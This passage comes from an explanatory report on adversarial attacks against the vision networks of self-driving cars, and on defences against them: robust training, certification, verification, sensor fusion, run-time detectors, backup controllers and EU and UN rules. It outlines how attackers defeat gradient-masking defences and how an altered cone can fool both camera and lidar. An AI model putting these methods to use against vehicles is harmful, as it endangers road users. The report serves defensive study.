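| ImageNet, 4/255 | Top model in Bunzel's survey | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% after asking how far larger networks and more data could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, and fitted the loss under attack with

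loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and E is what remains however large both become. B and E also depend on how realistic the artificial images are. Even with perfect images, the fitted curve levels off at about 90% accuracy. Getting there would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation behind the record network. The estimate assumes the training methods of 2024, and better algorithms would lower it.

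To find out why the curve stops at 90%, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. Their average accuracy was about 64%, 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. If people labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed their original class. On 39% of those, the network and most of the human labellers made the same mistake.

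Three labellers from the research team are a weak basis for a human benchmark, and the attack targeted the network, not them. But the study qualifies the usual assumption that a perturbation of 8/255 leaves the correct label unchanged. The assumption seems to hold for ordinary networks, which fail long before a person would label the picture differently. A very robust network may fail only once a 32-by-32-pixel picture of a horse has begun to look like something else, and the benchmark then counts its answer as wrong. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, which still leaves a wide gap.

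A network can be robust within a perturbation budget and still classify images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, on each of which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one classifier labelled a picture "lion" and the other labelled it "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched a participant's choice about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it about 86% of the time.

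The design fixes the average at 50%, because whenever two classifiers disagree, a person can agree with only one. One of the four could still have done clearly better than the others, but none did. The fairer comparison is with 17 robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

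### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences looked better than adversarial training when their inventors tested them. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine that had just appeared at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence deprived the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Attacks tailored to each defence broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

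The paper that introduced the leaderboard, *RobustBench* (2020), excludes three types of defence because they often only make gradient attacks harder. Each has a known countermeasure:

- **Zero gradients.** Suppose that the defence rounds every pixel value down to a multiple of 32. Raising a value from 100 to 101 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. The attacker rounds as usual when computing the output, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step were absent.
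- **Randomness.** If the defence resizes or shifts each image at random, a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages gradients over many random draws, as in the attack on the 3D-printed turtle.
- **A loop at test time.** Some defences repeatedly adjust an image to clean it before classifying it, and gradients through a long loop may vanish or explode. Because the cleaned image resembles the original, the attacker can again compute the gradient as if the step were absent.

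The leaderboard includes four published defences with robust accuracy below 2%. Higher up, it lists results for components that researchers added to already robust networks. The table's second column gives the original network's robust accuracy, and the last column includes attacks adapted to the added component.

| Added component | Original network | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known attack |
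|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on an earlier network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

In all three cases, the component seemed to help until someone attacked it specifically, and then the network scored slightly worse than it had without the component. Bunzel's top ImageNet model also uses MeanSparse, and its 62.12% robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack alone, so the true figure may be a few points lower.

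Diffusion-based purification adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to remove it, in the hope of removing the perturbation too. In 2025, Kassis and colleagues traced much of its apparent robustness to incorrectly computed gradients and to tests that ran the random purification process only once on each altered image.

Most of the rise from 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10 has therefore come from scaling up adversarial training, with bigger networks and millions of artificial images. Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, which could mean that progress has stalled or that fewer researchers are submitting models. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still described networks as nowhere near as robust as human vision.

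### Certificates from random noise

A certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's output, so no attack within that budget can succeed. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of test images for which a program completes such a proof. This gives a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack gives an upper bound. One small CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, both at 8/255, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. This robustness came with a severe loss of ordinary accuracy, since the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

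Randomized smoothing produces certificates for networks of any size. The classifier adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and outputs the most frequent label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change that output. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most frequent label and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the same inverse normal function as in the formula for the concentric spheres.

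If σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. The formula holds because moving the image a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, which can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most r/σ for any network. At r = 0.32, r/σ is 1.28, which could bring the top label down from 90% to 50%. The runner-up could rise from 10% to 50% over the same distance, so the two labels cannot tie at any shorter distance.

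Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.5 brightness levels gives an L2 norm of 0.32. Covering the full 8/255 budget would take a radius of 1.74. A noise level of 0.25 can't provide that in practice, because p_A can only be estimated by sampling. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, this establishes with 99.9% confidence only that p_A exceeds 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 0.95. Stronger noise extends the radius but also hides the object. At 36 frames a second, 100,000 copies per frame would mean running the network 3.6 million times a second.

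The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the label is correct. If the network classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign in 90% of the noisy copies, smoothing certifies the "speed limit" label.

### Bounds that pass from neuron to neuron

Bound propagation starts with the range of values that each pixel can take within the budget and, without sampling, computes the range that every neuron can then take, layer by layer. If the correct class has the highest score throughout the final range, the network is robust for that image.

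Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and two neurons that output zero whenever their sum is negative:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The margin of the correct class is s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5, which is 0.3 for the original input. With a budget of 0.12, x₁ lies between 0.48 and 0.72, and x₂ between 0.28 and 0.52. So h₁ lies between 0.76 and 1.24, and h₂ between 0 and 0.44. The lowest possible margin appears to be 0.76 − 0.44 − 0.5 = −0.18, so the proof fails.

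No attack exists, however. The bound combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.48, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.72. Better verifiers carry formulas from layer to layer instead of bare ranges, and split a neuron into cases if its sum could be positive or negative:

- If x₁ − x₂ is positive, s = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.06.
- If it is negative, h₂ is zero and s = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.26.

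The margin is positive in both cases, so the proof is complete. However, the number of cases can double with every undecided neuron, so three hundred undecided neurons could produce about 10⁹⁰ cases. Verifiers therefore split only when they must and discard whole groups of cases with a single bound.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between such programs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting the problem into cases. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest classifies ImageNet photographs, and some of its problems allow a change to only one pixel while others allow changes to all 150,528 values. A network's inclusion in the contest does not mean that programs can verify it for every image and budget.

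Networks with architectures that are harder to verify are much smaller. The two vision transformers in the contest each had about 70,000 parameters, two or three layers, and roughly 60% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The perturbation budget was 1/255, and a verification program had 100 seconds per image. The driving network TCP is more than 300 times as large as either transformer. Even *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, which trains networks specifically to be easy to verify, uses networks with only seven layers.

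### Proofs about a whole loop

The best-known proofs about a control network concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. One version stores the advice in 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden neurons. Each network receives the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, along with the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. In 2017, Katz and colleagues built a solver called Reluplex and used it to prove properties of these networks. One was that a network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The solver also found inputs that violated some of the other properties.

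Each turn an aircraft makes changes the network's next input, so a proof that each piece of advice is sensible doesn't prove that the aircraft stay apart. Reachability analysis accounts for this feedback. It starts with the set of all possible initial states, computes a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps computed.

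For example, let a car be at most 0.4 metres from the lane centre. It measures its offset y with an error n of up to 0.1 metres and corrects half the measured offset at each step, so its next offset is

y − 0.5(y + n) = 0.5y − 0.5n.

After one step the car is within 0.25 metres of the centre, after two within 0.175, and it never leaves the original range. But a program that treats the measurement as independent of y subtracts half the measurement's range of ±0.5 from y's range of ±0.4 and gets ±0.65, then more than ±1 metre at the next step. The same looseness in the bounds that made the two-neuron proof fail grows with each pass through the control loop, so a verifier has to track how the quantities depend on one another.

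Tools for verifying closed-loop systems that contain neural networks have their own annual competition. Sasaki (2026) describes it as complementary to VNN-COMP, which tests networks in isolation. In 2026, the competition applied four tools to 12 problems.

Verifying a system that uses a camera poses another problem, which faster tools won't solve. A proof must begin with an exact description of the inputs it covers. For ACAS Xu, that is a range for each of five numbers. For a braking system, it would be the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, which nobody can write down. It is easy to define a small range around each pixel value in one stored photograph, but a moving car will almost never record an image within those ranges.

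TaxiNet is a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway or taxiway from camera images. To make a controller based on it easier to verify, *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* replaced the camera with an image generator, itself a neural network. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers representing other variation in the scene. The generator and controller together form one network with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, which a verifier can handle. VNN-COMP 2025 included a problem based on this combined network. Another problem in the competition used generated images of a vehicle ahead, up to 64 pixels square. Verifiers had to check whether a network's estimate of the distance to the vehicle stayed close to the distance given to the generator.

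In 2023, Păsăreanu and colleagues measured how often TaxiNet confused one position with another on representative images. They then used those error rates in place of the camera and network to compute the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway.

Both methods give results for the whole loop, but these apply only to the kinds of images used to derive them. The first proof holds for images that the generator can produce, and someone must still show that these include what the real camera records. The second holds if errors occur at the measured rates, but an attacker who causes errors deliberately can change those rates. Neither covers a pattern painted on the taxiway unless the original images included such patterns.

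### Stickers and light lie outside the budget

Adversarial training and certificates both cover only perturbations within a chosen budget, such as an L∞ budget of 8/255 for each pixel value. Black tape on a white part of a sign changes pixel values by nearly the full brightness range, about 30 times that budget. A sticker that fills 20 by 20 pixels and changes each colour value by 0.8 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 27.7, compared with a certified radius of 0.32 in the smoothing example. A lamp that brightens the whole image by 0.2 changes pixel values by more than six times the L∞ budget.

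Raising the budget enough to cover tape doesn't help, because it would also allow the uniform grey image that no classifier can label. The defender needs a different kind of budget, such as one that allows any change within a small patch, or any brightening that a lamp of a given power could cause. Researchers can train a network against such changes, and in some cases certify it against them, but only if they anticipate them. To cover McAfee's two-inch strip of tape, a proof would have had to hold for opaque strips of at least that length, anywhere on the sign, and from every distance at which the camera could read the sign.

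## Protecting the vehicle when its network can be fooled

Tape, stickers and light fall outside the perturbation budgets that robust training and certificates cover, so a manufacturer has to assume that someone can make the network produce a wrong output. The rest of the vehicle may still catch the error by comparing the output with another sensor, an earlier frame or a map, or it can hand control to a simpler program or a person. Each of these safeguards makes ordinary trips worse, usually by causing needless braking or slower reactions.

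### Combining cameras with lidar and radar

Paint that misleads a camera barely changes what a lidar measures. As long as one sensor is right, software that combines their readings could in principle recover the correct answer. If an attack fooled the camera on 50% of approaches and the lidar on 10%, and these failures were independent, it would fool both on only 5%.

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) challenged the assumption that the two sensors fail independently. An object's shape affects both the camera image and the lidar points, so changing the shape can fool both. The attack starts with a 3D model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moves points on its surface until neither sensor's network detects it. The result looks like a slightly worn or broken cone.

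The search takes thousands of steps, and printing a new cone and driving past it at each step would be impractical, so the researchers simulated both sensors. Many lidar networks take summaries as input, such as the average height of the points in each cell of a grid, instead of individual points. A point is either in a cell or not, which gives the attacker no useful gradient, so Cao and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no test with a smooth approximation.

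Researchers attacked the fusion software in Apollo and Autoware.AI with three types of object, each in 100 recorded driving scenes. The attack succeeded more than 91% of the time when they had full knowledge of the software, and about 75% of the time when they computed the object on different fusion software. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit an altered traffic cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

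In physical tests, a lidar on a real vehicle missed the printed object in 107 of 108 frames, but the team tested camera and lidar together only on a miniature scene, where the object evaded both at 85% to 90% of positions. None of the physical tests showed a moving car failing to stop for a printed cone. Hitting a hollow plastic cone would do little damage, so the danger depends on what the attacker puts inside or behind it.

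The attack did not target radar, but radar may not help much. Plastic reflects radar weakly, and many systems discount stationary radar echoes because bridges and manhole covers produce them too. Cao and colleagues also doubt that automatic emergency braking would protect the car. They cite a test in which the systems in popular car models failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time, and note that a car that stops suddenly may be hit from behind.

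An attacker could instead attack each sensor separately, such as with stickers for the camera and laser pulses for the lidar, but would then have to synchronise the attacks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, describes attacks on fused sensors as an emerging threat.

Fusion can also fail when only one sensor is under attack, as it did for Transfuser in the CARLA tests. A second sensor helps only if the software gives it enough weight when the two disagree. However, a car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle also brakes for the false alarms of both.

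### Ignoring brief detections

A car can also wait to react until an object has appeared in several camera frames in a row. Suppose someone flashes a stop sign on a roadside screen for less than a fifth of a second. A camera recording 20 frames a second captures the sign in at most four frames, so a car that waits for five in a row ignores it.

The same rule applies to a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead. A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres a second and needs 16.1 metres to stop when braking at 6 metres per second squared. The table is for a detector that finds the pedestrian in every frame and brakes that act at once.

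| Detections required in a row | Longest false detection ignored | Extra distance before braking | Result for the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 m | Car stops 3.9 m short |
| 5 | 4 frames | 2.8 m | Car stops 1.1 m short |
| 11 | 10 frames | 6.9 m | Car hits at 22 km/h |
| 21 | 20 frames | 13.9 m | Car hits at 39 km/h |

If the detector misses the pedestrian at random in one frame out of ten, each miss restarts the count. The average delay under the 11-frame rule rises from 0.5 seconds to about 1.0, in which time the vehicle travels about 14 metres.

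One remedy is to use different rules for different objects. A car that first detects a stop sign from 45 metres away has room to wait half a second, so the strict rule could apply to signs and a looser one to people. An attacker would then have more success with a false pedestrian than with a false sign. Another remedy is to brake gently at the first detection and fully once the software confirms it. Braking at 2 metres per second squared during the half-second wait would cut the impact speed in the 11-frame case from 22 km/h to 9 km/h. A false detection would then slow the car by about 4 km/h instead of stopping it.

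None of this helps against a printed pattern that misleads the network in nearly every frame. Attacks on OpenPilot's lane model and the redesigned stop-sign attacks showed that such patterns are possible.

### Maps and location rules

A map is hard to attack with a sticker because it doesn't come from the car's camera. In the CARLA tests, which show the clearest measured benefit, a rule based on the GPS route blocked false steering but not false stops.

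A car could accept the camera's reading of a speed limit only if it is no higher than the limit on the map. This rule would reject McAfee's altered sign but allow a temporary lower limit at roadworks. But if a road's limit has risen from 30 to 50 mph, the car would drive at 30 until someone updates the map. The rule would also accept a 65 mph sign misread as 25, leaving the car 40 mph slower than the traffic behind it.

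To use a map, a car needs a trustworthy position, and an attacker with a radio transmitter can jam or imitate satellite positioning signals. A map also can't list pedestrians, stopped vans or fallen cones. The commercial cars that remember signs build a kind of map from their own detections, so it can include a false sign.

### Detectors that run while the car drives

A run-time detector checks the input for signs of tampering. Sahu and colleagues built one, called AD², to recognise the three camera attacks in their driving tests (blur, coloured stripes and false objects). It takes the current and previous images from three cameras, and a small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One module then compares images from different cameras, whose views overlap, and another compares the current images with the previous ones. The detector outputs "benign" or the name of one of the three attacks.

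On 4,450 test inputs from a route not used in training, AD² made no errors. It took 0.16 milliseconds per input on a workstation graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h moves about 2 millimetres. The best rival detector scored 98.1% and took 0.26 milliseconds.

The test produced no false alarms, but it included only 1,780 unaltered inputs. Zero errors in 1,780 independent trials is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.17%, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove most isolated false alarms, but it would add the same kind of delay as in the pedestrian example.

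AD² also learned from examples of the same three attacks it faced in the test. Two rival methods instead flagged images that differed from normal ones. Both recognised all the blurred images but did no better than chance on false objects. How AD² would handle a fourth attack is unknown. A sticker on a real sign might be especially difficult, because overlapping cameras all record it and it stays in place from one frame to the next, so it passes both consistency checks.

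An attacker who knows about a detector can try to fool both it and the driving network. Carlini and Wagner fooled ten detection methods this way in 2017. Sahu and colleagues assumed an attacker who didn't know about AD², and they argue that evading it would take sound waves or electromagnetic signals too precise to be practical. That argument doesn't cover their false-object attack, which alters the image data directly. They also tested the detector on recorded images without connecting it to the car's controls, so the accuracy figure doesn't show how many crashes it would prevent.

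### A simpler controller in reserve

An alarm is useful only if the car can do something safer in response. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller with precomputed actions, such as parking safely, but leave this to future work. The usual design pairs a complex controller, which drives most of the time, with a simple one that engineers can analyse fully. A monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent a crash.

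For an obstacle ahead, the monitor has to switch before the gap falls below

v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the car's speed, t is the time needed to switch and start braking, and a is the braking rate. At 50 km/h, with t = 0.2 seconds and a = 6 metres per second squared, this comes to 18.9 metres. The calculation involves no neural network, but the measured gap might. If an attack makes the gap seem 5 metres longer than it is, the car hits the obstacle at 28 km/h even though the backup works as designed. The backup therefore needs a measurement that the attack doesn't affect.

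The trigger is another weak point. A monitor that relies on confidence in the network, as Nvidia's does, may not react, because attacks can produce wrong answers with very high confidence. An attacker may also want to trigger the switch. If every alarm stops the car, a pattern that only sets off the detector can stop it on a motorway, which is dangerous.

There is little measured evidence that such safeguards help. Interfuser's safety controller may have limited the damage from attacks in the CARLA tests, but it drove so cautiously that the car failed to finish the route in time even without an attack.

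### Human supervision

A driver sees the road independently of the car's network and knows what the car should do. This was enough protection in McAfee's test, where the car accelerated gradually, but a driver would usually react too late to the lane patch designed by Sato and colleagues.

The altered traffic cone lies between these cases. Suppose the car normally slows for obstacles at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h it should start braking 48 metres from the cone, and the driver's first sign of a problem is that it fails to do so. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds has 27 metres left and can stop easily, but a less attentive one who takes 2.5 seconds has 13.5 metres left and hits the cone at about 20 km/h. A driver whose car has braked correctly hundreds of times has little reason to check that it starts braking on time.

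A run-time detector could warn the driver, but only if its alarms are rare enough to be worth taking seriously. Such warnings wouldn't help in robotaxis, which have no driver.

### What the rules require

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

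The article specifies no test or numerical requirement. It requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but adversarial examples appear in the paragraph on cybersecurity, so the benchmarks might not cover them. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identified legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The amendments of July 2026 left the wording of Article 15 unchanged.

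The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates, so that Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, meaning models that an authority must approve before sale. The EU's vehicle laws are listed in Section B of Annex I, where only a few other articles of the Act apply. However, when the Commission writes detailed rules on AI safety components under the two main vehicle laws, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15, into account, according to the European Commission's *Article 109* and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858*. This duty has applied since 27 July 2026, but the Commission could fulfil it without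 setting a robustness threshold.

Robots are now in a similar position because the amendments moved machinery to Section B as well. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets specific rules for vehicle cybersecurity. A manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cyber risks, carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" for each vehicle type, and test its security measures. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures, focusing on the highest risks. The manufacturer must also log data that could help investigators analyse an attack. These logs might reveal attacks that are now mistaken for ordinary errors.

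The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A manufacturer could argue that a sticker on a road sign falls outside this definition because it touches no component of the car, but the regulation's definition of a threat is broad enough to support the opposite view. Each authority sets its own minimum performance levels and shares them with the others through a secure database. These levels are the closest thing to a pass mark in any of these rules, but they are not common to all authorities, and the regulation does not require them to cover adversarial examples.

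The newest UN rules cover automated driving as a whole. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN's vehicle forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises one of the two instruments, a global technical regulation that requires a safety management system, tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitoring after release. The manufacturer must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that the regulation uses this approach instead of a single performance threshold.

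The second instrument, draft UN Regulation No. 185, covers type approval and is not yet in force. According to a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

On the same day, China published a mandatory standard for automated driving that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 car must perform a "minimum risk maneuver" if the human doesn't take over when asked. This rule requires a form of backup controller, but an attack the car doesn't notice would not trigger a request to take over.

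Two industry standards deal with errors that occur when nothing has broken. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards from the limits of a system's design, such as a camera dazzled by low sun, but excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends safety engineering to AI components in road vehicles. Manufacturers who follow it derive their own safety requirements and argue that they have met them. The US standards agency NIST published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, in March 2025. It classifies adversarial examples as evasion attacks and reviews known defences, but it is a voluntary guide to terms and methods.

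None of these documents sets a common test or pass mark for adversarial robustness. A required robust accuracy at 8/255 would be easy to check but would be a poor guide to how the car handles tape on a sign. A test of the whole vehicle, such as a limit on how often it runs an altered stop sign, would be more relevant, but the regulator would have to decide which attack to use. A car could pass a test with fixed patterns and then fail against new ones designed for it, as the simulated car did when Wang and colleagues redesigned the stop-sign attacks.
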